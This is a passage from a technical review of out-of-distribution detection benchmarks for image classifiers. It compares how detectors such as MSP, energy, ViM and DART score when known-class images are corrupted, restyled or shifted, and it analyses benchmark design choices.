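| OOD, tuning | OpenImage-O | 1,763 |
| Near-OOD | SSB-hard | 49,000 |
| Near-OOD | NINCO | 5,879 |
| Far-OOD | iNaturalist, Textures and the rest of OpenImage-O | about 31,000 |
| csID, full-spectrum only | ImageNet-C, random sample | 10,000 |
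| csID, full-spectrum only | ImageNet-R, all | 30,000 |
| csID, full-spectrum only | ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 |

The ImageNet-C sample covers the 15 corruptions and five severities evenly, with about 133 images for each combination. The OOD sets are the same in both settings, so any difference between a detector's two scores comes from the csID images. Zhang and colleagues did not change ImageNet's training set, so anyone can test an existing ImageNet classifier without retraining it.

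The OOD tuning images come from the same collection as OpenImage-O, one of the far-OOD test sets. Tuning on them could in principle give a detector information about that test set, but Lee and Kang's results suggest that choosing a single constant on such images does little harm.

### Near and far by measured difficulty

Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets for CIFAR-10 into near and far by content. Pictures of objects such as bottles and apples are near-OOD, while digits, textures and scenes are far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that they could not say clearly which new classes were close in meaning, so they sorted those OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them, calling the hard sets near-OOD and the easy ones far-OOD.

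Sorting test sets by difficulty this way is reasonable, but it makes some conclusions circular. Near-OOD images are harder to detect than far-OOD images on ImageNet because the groups were chosen by difficulty. Zhang and colleagues also observe that progress has been slower on near-OOD images. This is partly circular too, since any test set on which detection had already improved a lot would have gone into the far-OOD group.

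A test set can also be difficult for reasons other than similarity to the known classes. For example, SSB-hard contains objects that belong to those classes. Places contains even more of these objects, so it might well count as near-OOD by this rule.

The order of difficulty can also change with the network. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* tests ten detectors on DINOv2, and five of them have a higher FPR95 on Textures (far-OOD) than on NINCO (near-OOD). The energy score, for example, has an FPR95 of 71.7% on Textures and 64.7% on NINCO.

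### Scores in the two settings

On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors falls by more than 10 points when the in-distribution test set includes the csID images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to flag shifted images of known classes as OOD.

The table combines the results of Zhang and colleagues with those of Guglielmo and Masana (2026), whose paper *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists full-spectrum scores for many of the leaderboard's detectors. Guglielmo and Masana's two near-OOD figures for MSP average 60.8%, which matches the 60.79% that Zhang and colleagues report. All the rows use a ResNet-50. The figures in the last column are unpublished and follow from the pooling rule.

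| Near-OOD AUROC | Standard | Full-spectrum | csID images alone (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 59.9% | 44.2% |
| Max-logit | 76.5% | 57.5% | 40.4% |
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47.1% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 56.6% | 39.2% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 49.9% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 53.5% |
| MOS | 72.9% | 66.2% | 60.2% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 52.5% | 34.9% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 51.8% | 34.5% |

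MOS loses the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. Unlike the others in the table, it changes how the network is trained. It sorts related classes into groups, and for each group the network learns to choose a class or classify the image as belonging to none of that group's classes. The greater tolerance of shifted images comes with lower classification accuracy, 72.8% compared with 76.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

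MSP, the simple baseline, also ranks higher on near-OOD in the full-spectrum setting than in the standard one. Of the 21 other methods in Guglielmo and Masana's full-spectrum table, nine beat it in the standard setting, but only four do in the full-spectrum setting: GradNorm, SHE, relative Mahalanobis distance and KLM, which compares the softmax probabilities with a template for each class.

Their own method, Ranked Activation Shift, sorts the values in an image's feature vector and replaces each one with the average value at that rank in the training images. The network then computes an energy score from the result. The method follows the usual pattern, scoring 76.8% on near-OOD in the standard setting, slightly above MSP, but 57.3% in the full-spectrum setting, 3.5 points below MSP. SCALE, a relative of ASH, has the best standard near-OOD score in their ResNet-50 results, at 81.3%, but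 their full-spectrum table does not include it.

### Unpacking the pooled score

The implied figures are valid only if the benchmark puts all the known images into one pool. Zhang and colleagues describe treating the ordinary and csID images "together as ID", and the published scores fit this description well. Guglielmo and Masana also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which for a detector no better than chance is roughly the share of test images that are OOD. RankFeat is close to chance on SSB-hard in the full-spectrum setting, with an AUROC of 50.3%, and its AUPR is 35.0%. That is close to the 34.0% OOD share in a pool of 95,000 known images and 49,000 from SSB-hard. With only the 45,000 ordinary images on the known side, the share would be 52.1%.

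Ordinary images make up 45,000 of the 95,000, or 47.4%, and csID images make up the other 52.6%. For MSP, the rule gives

$$60.79 = 0.474 \times 76.02 + 0.526 \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{csID}},$$

so the AUROC on csID images alone is about 47%, slightly below chance. The pooled 60.79% looks like weak but useful detection only because nearly half the known images are ordinary photographs.

Classification accuracy falls from 76.18% on ordinary images to 54.35% on the pool, which by the same calculation implies an accuracy of about 35% on csID images. Many of the images that MSP scores low are therefore ones that the classifier gets wrong, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept such images.

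The implied column also shows differences between detectors that do not appear in the standard test. MSP and energy score almost the same on ordinary photographs, at 76.0% and 75.9%, but differ by about eight points on csID images. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-OOD, where energy did worse than MSP whenever the known images were corrupted or restyled.

FPR95 is a more practical measure. In OpenOOD, it is the share of in-distribution images that a detector wrongly rejects instead of classifying when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images. Adding csID images therefore does not change the threshold, and the pooled rate is an exact weighted average of the rates for ordinary ImageNet images and csID images. At the threshold for NINCO, MSP wrongly rejects 57% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and about 86% of csID images. At the threshold for SSB-hard, it rejects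 74% and about 93%.

### How the mix of images affects the score

ImageNet-R supplies 60% of the csID images because it is the largest of the three sets that OpenOOD uses. If Zhang and colleagues had included all 3.75 million images in ImageNet-C instead of a sample, ordinary photographs would make up about 1% of the known pool, and the full-spectrum score would depend almost entirely on how detectors handle corrupted images.

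On ImageNet-200, MSP's near-OOD AUROC falls from 83.3% in the standard test to 54.4% in the full-spectrum test, a loss of 29 points compared with 15 on ImageNet-1K. Most of the extra loss seems to come from a larger share of csID images rather than from a worse detector. ImageNet-200 uses all 30,000 images in ImageNet-R but only the fifth of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 that matches its classes. If it keeps 90% of the ordinary validation images for testing, as ImageNet-1K does, its in-distribution test set has about 9,000 ordinary images and 34,000 csID images. The implied AUROC on csID images is then about 47%, the same as on ImageNet-1K, though the match is partly luck because the two benchmarks use different networks.

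The three csID sets probably contribute very unequally to the loss. In the 2026 paper *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning*, most post-hoc detectors reach an AUROC of only 54% to 59% when telling ordinary ImageNet photographs from mildly shifted images such as ImageNet-V2, and about 74% to 76% for stronger shifts. So detectors score ImageNet-V2 almost like ordinary images. If MSP separated ImageNet-V2 from the near-OOD sets as well as it separates ordinary photographs from them, its AUROC on the other 40,000 csID images would have to be about 40% to produce the published score.

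Guglielmo and Masana's tables separate the results by OOD set but not by csID set. Also reporting each detector's AUROC separately for ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 would let readers choose how to weight the three sets.

### Results for each new-class set

The near-OOD average hides a difference between its two datasets. The next table uses Guglielmo and Masana's figures for a ResNet-50, and its last three columns are again calculated with the pooling rule.

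| AUROC | MSP, standard | MSP, full-spectrum | MSP, csID alone | SHE, csID alone | ViM, csID alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.1% | 56.7% | 42.8% | 46.5% | 28.2% |
| NINCO | 80.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 53.3% | 41.6% |
| iNaturalist | 88.4% | 76.4% | 65.5% | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Textures | 82.4% | 69.3% | 57.5% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 84.9% | 71.3% | 59.1% | 68.3% | 61.1% |

MSP falls below chance on csID images only against SSB-hard, where known objects in the OOD images lower the figure. Against NINCO it reaches 51.4%, which is still very poor but means that MSP barely separates shifted known objects from new ones, rather than systematically giving the new ones higher confidence.

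ViM's results vary far more. A csID image outscores a Textures image 89% of the time but an SSB-hard image only 28% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that ViM gives low scores to images that resemble textures, which would explain why it does well on Textures even when the known images are drawings or noisy photographs. ViM's full-spectrum average over all five sets is 69.1%, higher than MSP's 67.7%. Without Textures, ViM would average 63.1% and MSP 67.3%.

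### Training on distorted images

Data augmentation makes training images more varied by altering them while keeping their labels. Zhang and colleagues tested six such methods, none designed for OOD detection. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of a photograph, gave the best near-OOD results. It reached 82.16% with ASH in the standard setting and 69.66% with SHE in the full-spectrum setting, 8.45 points more than SHE on the ordinary network.

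One possible reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that training on varied images makes a network rely less on spurious features. These are patterns, such as fine high-frequency detail, that correlate with a label but have nothing to do with its meaning. A new-class image that contains the same patterns can receive a high score, but it should score lower if the network relies on them less.

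Another, simpler explanation for the full-spectrum gains is that csID images are more like the training data of a network trained on distorted images, so it classifies more of them correctly. The pooling rule allows a rough test of this, using MSP's near-OOD scores and the published accuracies.

| Training | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC | AUROC on csID (implied) | Accuracy on csID (implied) |
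|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47.1% | 34.7% |
| RandAugment | 76.6% | 61.4% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| RegMixup | 77.0% | 61.3% | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| StyleAugment | 75.8% | 62.1% | 49.8% | 38.1% |
| PixMix | 76.9% | 62.5% | 49.6% | 39.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 63.1% | 50.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 63.5% | 51.7% | 40.8% |

The networks rank in almost the same order by AUROC on csID images as by accuracy on them. The clearest example is StyleAugment, which repaints photographs in the style of artworks. It slightly lowers AUROC on ordinary photographs but raises it by 2.7 points on csID images. RegMixup, which blends pairs of training images, raises AUROC by a point on ordinary photographs but hardly at all on csID images. The full-spectrum gains for MSP therefore seem to come mostly from the classifier recognising more shifted images. However, seven networks are too few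 to confirm this, and SHE's much larger gain with AugMix may have another cause.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares ResNet-50s trained with different recipes and reports AUROC separately for known images that the network classifies correctly and incorrectly. Applying the same split to csID images would show whether augmentation improves the scores of images that both networks classify correctly, or only increases the number that they classify correctly.

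Augmentation helps much less with far-OOD images. In the full-spectrum setting, GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC falls from 83.5% to 81.3% with AugMix, to 76.1% with RandAugment and to 70.0% with PixMix. SHE stays at 83% with AugMix but loses about six points with RandAugment or PixMix. Zhang and colleagues leave the reason open. The csID images cannot be the whole cause, because some detectors also score lower in the standard setting, which excludes those images. PixMix, for example, lowers ASH's standard far-OOD score from 95.7% to 92.2%. PixMix mixes fractals and similar patterns into the training images, which might make a network more likely to mistake pictures of patterns for in-distribution images.

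The near-OOD gains also do not always carry over to a smaller network. On ImageNet-200, StyleAugment and DeepAugment each lower MSP's standard near-OOD score by about two points and also reduce accuracy. Of the six methods, only AugMix improves both MSP and ASH on ImageNet-200, and it raises their near-OOD scores by at most half a point.

### Vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2

Zhang and colleagues also compared two networks with much broader pretraining, CLIP and DINOv2, with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K. They used CLIP without ImageNet training and added a trained linear layer to DINOv2. CLIP was clearly better than the transformer on far-OOD in both settings, but the near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 was better than the transformer in every comparison.

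*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* gives more recent results for DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer (ViT), each with a newly trained linear layer. The table averages the paper's results for SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Near-OOD AUROC | ViT, standard | ViT, full-spectrum | DINOv2, standard | DINOv2, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2% | 57.7% | 69.7% | 53.8% |
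| SHE | 65.6% | 53.2% | 74.3% | 44.4% |
| FDBD | 71.7% | 57.0% | 73.5% | 57.4% |
| OODD | 74.6% | 66.1% | 78.8% | 58.2% |
| OCO | 77.5% | 62.5% | 76.7% | 62.9% |

FDBD uses an image's distance from the boundaries between classes. OODD collects likely OOD features while it processes the test images. OCO, the paper's own method, splits an image into six parts, classifies each part and checks whether the same combination of labels occurred in the training images.

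With the energy score, DINOv2 does worse than the supervised transformer in both settings, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The results probably differ because the supervised networks differ. Energy averages 82.0% over the five OOD sets on the transformer in this table, but 72.4% on the one that Guglielmo and Masana tested. DINOv2 falls between the two at 80.6%, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which supervised ViT it is compared with.

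SHE's performance changes even more between networks. On the ResNet-50 it loses less than most detectors in the full-spectrum setting, but on DINOv2 it loses 30 points and ends below chance. A detector's tolerance of shifted images on one network is therefore a poor predictor of its tolerance on another.

OODD's 66.1% may be a mistake. On the supervised transformer, its AUROC on SSB-hard rises from 72.1% to 73.0% when the csID images are counted as known, while on NINCO it falls from 77.1% to 59.1%. OODD learns from the test images as they arrive, so its scores can change with the mix of images, and the pooling rule does not apply to it. But that does not explain why its AUROC rises on one set and falls so far on the other, and on DINOv2 its AUROC on SSB-hard falls by 21 points.

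OCO has the best full-spectrum near-OOD score on DINOv2, where its implied AUROC on csID images is about 50%. Its gain on SSB-hard is hard to interpret. The OCO paper opens with a picture of a dog beside a shark, which the method is supposed to flag because the two do not normally occur together. By Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule, the picture is not OOD, because it contains a dog. Many SSB-hard images also contain a known object, and a method that flags unusual combinations could raise its score by rejecting some of them.

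In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AugMix and SHE achieved a near-OOD score of 69.66% on a ResNet-50, and neither of these 2026 papers reports one as high. The networks differ, so the comparison is not strict, but neither newer scoring formulas nor DINOv2's broader pretraining has clearly improved full-spectrum detection of near-OOD images.

### How often papers report the full-spectrum setting

The full-spectrum test does not seem to have become routine, although it has been part of OpenOOD since 2023 and needs no new OOD images. Of four papers from 2026 that test detectors on both new classes and shifted images, only two use OpenOOD's full-spectrum sets. The object co-occurrence paper reports the results in its main text, while Guglielmo and Masana report theirs in a supplement. Four papers are too few to estimate how often the whole field uses the test.

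The third paper, by Liu and colleagues, builds its own test with shifted images from known classes. One version takes these images from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Another combines ImageNet-R with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The test has a similar aim to OpenOOD's, but its scores are not comparable with those on the OpenOOD leaderboard.

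The fourth, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), takes most of its new-class sets and its rival detectors from OpenOOD but reverses the role of the shifted images by counting ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-ES as OOD. A detector therefore scores higher for rejecting, for example, a cartoon of a dog.

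## Benchmarks in which known and new classes both change appearance

OpenOOD's full-spectrum test deliberately changes the appearance of the known classes but leaves the new-class images as they were in their source datasets. A detector has to score a cartoon beagle above a photograph of a fur seal, and it is never tested on a cartoon fur seal. The new-class images have shifts of their own, such as the close-up surfaces in Textures, but nobody chose or measured these. The score therefore depends partly on whether the known or new classes look stranger. For example, ViM's results against Textures and SSB-hard are very different.

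Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), who created the ImageNet-X benchmark, argue that the full-spectrum design makes it hard to separate the effects of the two shifts.

### Four ways to pair the images

A crude detector could accept every image with the usual appearance and reject every other image, regardless of class. Its AUROC would depend entirely on which kinds of image a benchmark compares. Known and new classes can each have the usual or a changed appearance, and researchers have now built tests for all four combinations.

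ImageNet-X, by Noda and colleagues, uses ordinary photographs for both known and new classes. Syn-IS, by Long and colleagues, pairs ordinary photographs of known classes with generated pictures of new ones, many in unusual styles. Liu and colleagues do roughly the reverse in one of their tests of CoOD, the detector that checks an object's parts. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) test their detector, DART, with the same corruption applied to known and new classes. The table shows the crude detector's AUROC for each pairing, counting ties as half.

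| | New classes, usual look | New classes, altered look |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes, usual look | ImageNet-X: 50% | Syn-IS: 100% |
| Known classes, altered look | CoOD's test: 0% | DART's test: 50% |

ImageNet-FS-X, an extension of ImageNet-X, pools all four pairings in nearly equal shares. The crude detector scores 50% on it, as a detector that cannot tell classes apart should. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, about half of the known images look altered. If the new-class images all looked ordinary, the crude detector would score about 24%. So a full-spectrum score below 50% does not mean that a detector is worse than chance at telling known classes from new ones.

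### ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X

Noda and colleagues take both the known and the new classes from ImageNet-1K. In WordNet, the 1,000 classes have 558 different parents. The researchers split the classes under each parent in half, then combine the halves into 500 known and 500 new classes. For example, "dalmatian" is known and "Great Pyrenees" is new. With 558 parents for 1,000 classes, at least 116 classes must be their parent's only child, so they have no sibling in the other group.

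ImageNet-FS-X adds ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and a sample of ImageNet-C, and splits each by the same class list. Each side of the split has about 50,000 images, half of them original ImageNet photographs. The paper lists 987 classes for ImageNet-R, which has only 200. If the labels used for the split contain the same mistake, some ImageNet-R images are on the wrong side and the full-spectrum scores are too low.

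All nine detectors in the study use CLIP. The table shows each detector's AUROCs and what it uses in addition to CLIP, the known class names and the test image.

| Detector | Extra information | SSB-hard and NINCO | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| GL-MCM | None | 67.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| NegLabel | Names of many other things | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
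| EOE | A language model's guesses at new classes | 67.9% | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIPN-A | Prompts designed for OOD detection | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| CoOp | 16 images per known class | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% |
| LoCoOp | 16 images per known class | 67.8% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| NegPrompt | 16 images per known class, learnt OOD prompts | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% |
| IDPrompt | One image per known class, learnt OOD prompts | 60.4% | 67.4% | 62.3% |

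Every detector's score drops by 3.7 to 7.3 points when altered images are added to both the known and the new classes. MCM falls from 74.32% to 68.83% and NegPrompt from 80.95% to 75.14%. A quarter of the pairs in ImageNet-FS-X still consist of two original photographs, so by the pooling rule MCM averages about 67% on the other three quarters.

Noda and colleagues conclude that methods trained on a few images lose more than methods without such training, because they pick up the look of those images. The evidence is weak, since the average losses are close, at 5.9 points with such training and 5.3 without. The method with the largest loss, CLIPN-A, also uses no training images from the known classes.

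The detectors rank in almost the same order on ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the ten ResNet-50 detectors compared earlier on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, the correlation between the standard and full-spectrum settings is only about 0.15. The difference may be partly because CLIP's detectors resemble one another more than those ten do, but the benchmarks are also designed differently. In OpenOOD, reacting to appearance mostly hurts a detector. In ImageNet-FS-X, it hurts when the detector must tell a drawn beagle (a known class) from a photographed fox (a new class), but helps when the beagle is photographed and the fox is drawn.

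Splitting ImageNet into known and new classes removes the difference in source but creates a new labelling problem. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation set, they found 4,150 mislabelled images that showed another ImageNet class. These errors don't affect which images count as known when all 1,000 classes are known. In ImageNet-X, they do whenever the right and wrong classes fall in different halves, which must happen often because the split deliberately separates sibling classes. If half of these images were on the wrong side, a perfect detector would score about 96%, and if all of them were, about 92%. Photographs that show objects from both halves, such as a desk with a monitor on it, lower the limit further.

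### Camera traps and satellite images

Wilds-FS-X applies the same design to two datasets with shifts that occur in real use. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 91 animal species as known classes and 90 other species plus the label "empty" as new classes. Its change of appearance comes from cameras in new locations. FMoW contains satellite images of 31 known and 31 new kinds of building or land use, and its change of appearance comes from images taken in different years.

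On the satellite images, all nine detectors are close to chance, with AUROCs from 51.4% to 56.4%. On the wildlife images, the AUROCs range from 57.6% to 78.7%, and the order of the detectors is very different. NegLabel is the best here, and NegPrompt, the best detector on ImageNet-X, is the worst.

These low scores probably have little to do with the change of appearance. Without extra training, CLIP classifies only 20.1% of the known satellite images correctly in the years that match the training set, and 22.6% in the other years. On wildlife images, the figures are 7.6% for familiar camera locations and 14.7% for new ones. CLIP does no worse on images from other years or new locations, so the main difficulty seems to be that it recognizes these classes poorly even without the change. A detector that compares an image with class names cannot work well if CLIP cannot match the known images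 to their own names.

Better classification does not always improve detection, either. CoOp, trained on sixteen images per class, raised wildlife accuracy to about 41%, but its AUROC was 71.4%, compared with 76.4% for plain MCM.

### Altered known classes against ordinary new ones

Detectors that react to appearance have the most difficulty when only the images of known classes are altered. *ΔEnergy* (2025) tests this case by treating a random 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and representing them with images from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2. The paper calls these images "closed-set OOD" and images of the other classes "open-set OOD". In this report's terms, the first group is csID and only the second is OOD.

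Liu and colleagues adapted this test for CoOD. They took images of 314 known classes from the same four altered or newly collected datasets and used original ImageNet photographs of the other 686 classes as the new ones. One of the four datasets, ImageNet-V2, looks much like ImageNet, so not every image of a known class is visibly altered.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 59.4% | 87.8% |
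| Max-logit | 61.3% | 87.1% |
| MCM | 66.3% | 80.0% |
| NegLabel | 68.5% | 82.5% |
| GL-MCM | 69.0% | 79.3% |
| CoOD, fast version | 68.3% | 80.2% |
| CoOD | 79.6% | 58.1% |
| CoOD with guessed new classes | 80.1% | 55.8% |

The 14 earlier methods range from 49.8% to 69.0%, so CoOD's lead of more than ten points is large. But CoOD also uses more information, including a language model's list of parts and a stored 1% of the training images, with which it compares how the parts are arranged. The researchers use validation images, or rotated and blurred pictures that stand in for new classes, to choose how to weight its two scores. The last version in the table also uses texts describing possible new classes.

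The fast version uses the same part names but compares them with the features of the whole image, without locating any parts. Its AUROC is no better than GL-MCM's, so the names alone do not explain the gain. Liu and colleagues credit the check on how the parts fit together, which should depend less on colour and texture. This is plausible, since a drawn teapot still has its spout and handle in the usual places. However, they did not test the two scores separately on these images.

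CoOD's advantage is smaller in another test from the same paper, which uses ObjectNet for the known classes and SUN, Places, iNaturalist and Textures for the new ones. On 104 classes, CoOD reaches 93.6%, compared with 89.3% for MCM and 98.4% for NegLabel. CSP, a newer method that, like NegLabel, uses names of other things, reaches 99.0%. CoOD reaches 99.2% when it is given guesses at the new classes. Naming the alternatives evidently helps much more when the new images show scenes and plants than when they show other ImageNet objects.

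### The same corruption on both sides

Snow degrades a camera's images of known and unknown objects alike. Lee and colleagues imitate this by applying ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, all at severity 5, to images of both known and new classes. The known classes come from ImageNet and the new ones from five separate datasets. The images arrive in unlabeled batches of 200, half from known classes and half from new ones.

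DART learns from these batches as they arrive. It starts by splitting the first batch into two groups by MSP and averaging the features of each group, which gives one reference point for known images and another for new ones. If $d_I$ and $d_O$ are an image's distances to these two points, its score is

$$s(x) = \frac{d_O}{d_I + d_O}.$$

For each later batch, DART uses this score to split the images into two groups, discards outliers and moves each reference point slightly towards its group's new average. It does this at several layers of the network and averages the scores. Every tenth batch, it uses MSP to check whether the two reference points have swapped places.

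The table gives AUROCs for a RegNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The last column shows ImageNet-O alone.

| Detector | Clean, five sets | Corrupted, five sets | Corrupted, ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% | 62.2% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% | 63.7% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| KNN | 75.9% | 37.8% | 53.7% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% | 54.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6% | 26.3% | 50.3% |
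| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 50.7% | 58.8% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% | 66.6% |

Eleven of the detectors use statistics from the training set. On clean images they average 84%, slightly more than the eight earlier detectors without such statistics. On corrupted images they average about 50%, while the other eight average 77%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the stored statistics, which describe clean images and don't match corrupted ones.

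The scores average 50% but range from 26% for Mahalanobis distance to 74% for OODD. Scores far below 50% are odd because they mean that a detector tends to rate a corrupted photograph of a known class as less familiar than a corrupted picture of a new one. Such scores occur on the four datasets from other sources but not on ImageNet-O, whose images come from the same larger collection as ImageNet. On ImageNet-O, Mahalanobis distance, KNN and ViM are near chance. It seems that the same corruption affects photographs from different sources differently, so corrupting both known and new classes does not make their appearance match.

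The collapse also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, KNN and ViM get 65.4% and 62.9% on corrupted images, about the same as MSP and energy. The CIFAR-100 network was trained on images distorted by AugMix, which may have made its features more stable. At severity 5, some images no longer show a recognisable object, so a score near 50% may be the best any detector could achieve on them.

On clean images, DART scores a suspiciously high 99.8% on ImageNet-O and 96.3% on Places. Bitterwolf and colleagues found objects from known classes in both sets. If those objects scored like ordinary known ones, even a perfect detector of new classes would reach only about 90% on ImageNet-O and 70% on Places. DART can exceed these limits only by rejecting those objects too. It has probably learnt to tell one collection of images from another, perhaps partly by low-level traces in the files, since it also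 uses the network's early layers.

Other experiments in the paper fit this explanation. With all five new-class sets mixed in one stream, DART's AUROC falls to 68.1% on a ResNet-50. When the known images have severity 5 and the new ones severity 1, it falls to 0.3%. DART then separates the two groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed, so it is sorting images by level of corruption and labeling the milder ones as known. Lee and colleagues consider such a mismatch unlikely when everything in view is exposed to the same weather.

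Unlike the other methods, DART also needs enough images from new classes in each batch. In a test with iNaturalist, its AUROC was 96.5% when half the images were from new classes and 70.3% when only a tenth were. Starting with five balanced batches and updating more slowly raised the 70.3% to 96.2%, but balanced batches can hardly be guaranteed in real use.

### Measuring how far each image has shifted

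The sorites paradox, or heap puzzle, inspired IS-OOD, Long and colleagues' graded benchmark. The paradox applies because images can differ from the known classes by small steps, with no single step marking where a new class begins.

They point to labels that overlap, such as "corn" and "food", and labels that leave things out, as when a picture of an athlete also shows a T-shirt. The overlapping labels support their argument better, because people can usually tell whether a T-shirt is visible by looking at the picture. A working detector must also accept or reject each image in the end, so grading postpones the choice of a cutoff.

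To measure the two shifts, they divide CLIP's features into a content half and an appearance half. Let $f$ be an image's feature vector, of length $l$, and let $W$ be a square matrix. Then

$$f_{\text{content}} = (fW)_{1,\dots,l/2}, \qquad f_{\text{appearance}} = (fW)_{l/2+1,\dots,l}.$$

The matrix $W$, which splits an embedding into a content half and an appearance half, is learned from captions alone because captions are easy to edit. For example, given "a photo of a fox", "a sketch of a fox" and "a photo of a lorry", training brings the content halves of the two fox captions closer together than those of the two photo captions, and does the opposite for the appearance halves. Another constraint keeps $W$ close to a rotation so that the split loses no information. The same matrix should also work for pictures, because CLIP places pictures and captions in a shared space.

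An image's content shift is the distance between its content half and that of the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image. Its appearance shift is calculated the same way from the other half. Each shift is divided into eight levels, which sorts the 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into 64 groups.

The split separates content from appearance fairly well. Using only the content half, CLIP classifies 67.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 70.1% for the full features. On ImageNet-R, the content half does slightly better than the full features, presumably because it ignores some of the style. The appearance half classifies only 7.3% of the ImageNet images correctly, but that is 73 times the rate of random guessing, so it still contains some information about the class.

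Real images do not fill the 64 groups evenly, and those with new subjects tend to look different too. There are 38,703 images at the highest level of both content and appearance shift, but only 898 with the highest content level and the lowest appearance level, and none with the reverse. The researchers leave out groups with too few images, so their average for the highest appearance level contains mostly images with a large content shift, which are easier to detect. This probably makes a change of appearance look less harmful than it is.

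Syn-IS fills the gaps with 5,000 generated images per group, in 51 styles including stained glass, manga and paper cut-outs. The table shows the average change in a detector's AUROC, in points, with each additional level.

| Change in AUROC per level | Content, real images | Appearance, real images | Content, generated images | Appearance, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
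| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

On generated images, Mahalanobis distance responds to style about as strongly as to content, while MSP hardly responds to style. But the known images in this test are all real photographs, so a detector can also improve its score by picking up signs that an image was generated. Long and colleagues suspect this happens, because most detectors already do better on generated images at the low content levels.

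The biggest risk in this design is that the choice of CLIP determines the results. The researchers describe CLIP as a fair "referee", on the assumption that its training covered all the images in the benchmark. A class that CLIP separates poorly from a known one gets a low content level, even if a person would see the difference at once. KNN may appear the most sensitive to content partly because it measures distance to nearby training images, much as the CLIP-based grading does. A CLIP-based detector would have an even clearer advantage. GradNorm and RankFeat respond little to content, and the researchers suggest this is because they use low-level features that CLIP does not extract. If so, the grading omits features that affect the results.

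### Two shifts, two separate tasks

Wang and colleagues treat detecting new classes and detecting changes in appearance as two separate tasks, and consider both useful. In their example, a self-driving car has a classifier trained to recognise other cars by day. The car needs one detector to flag a bicycle as a new class and another to detect nightfall, when the classifier may be less reliable.

New classes and changes in appearance are tested separately. The main test for new classes compares ImageNet with SSB-easy and SSB-hard. The main test for appearance compares ordinary ImageNet photographs with ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, and a detector does well if it gives the altered images lower scores. Further tests use birds, cars and aircraft, including photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds.

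The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet-50. The last two rows are for max-logit scoring after training with Outlier Exposure, which teaches the network to be uncertain about a large set of extra images.

| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB-easy | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.6% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| Max-logit | 67.9% | 86.7% | 80.3% | 75.1% |
| Energy | 68.1% | 87.0% | 79.8% | 75.0% |
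| ODIN | 63.7% | 85.6% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 61.8% | 80.5% | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M | 64.1% | 82.0% | 79.4% | 72.6% |

Wang and colleagues recommend max-logit and energy for detecting both changed appearance and new classes. On ImageNet, the two scores beat MSP by 3 to 7 points at detecting changed appearance, but all three perform almost equally at detecting new classes. Sensitivity to appearance is a disadvantage in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, where energy's performance drops more than MSP's when altered images are counted as known. Whether energy is the better detector therefore depends on the user's task.

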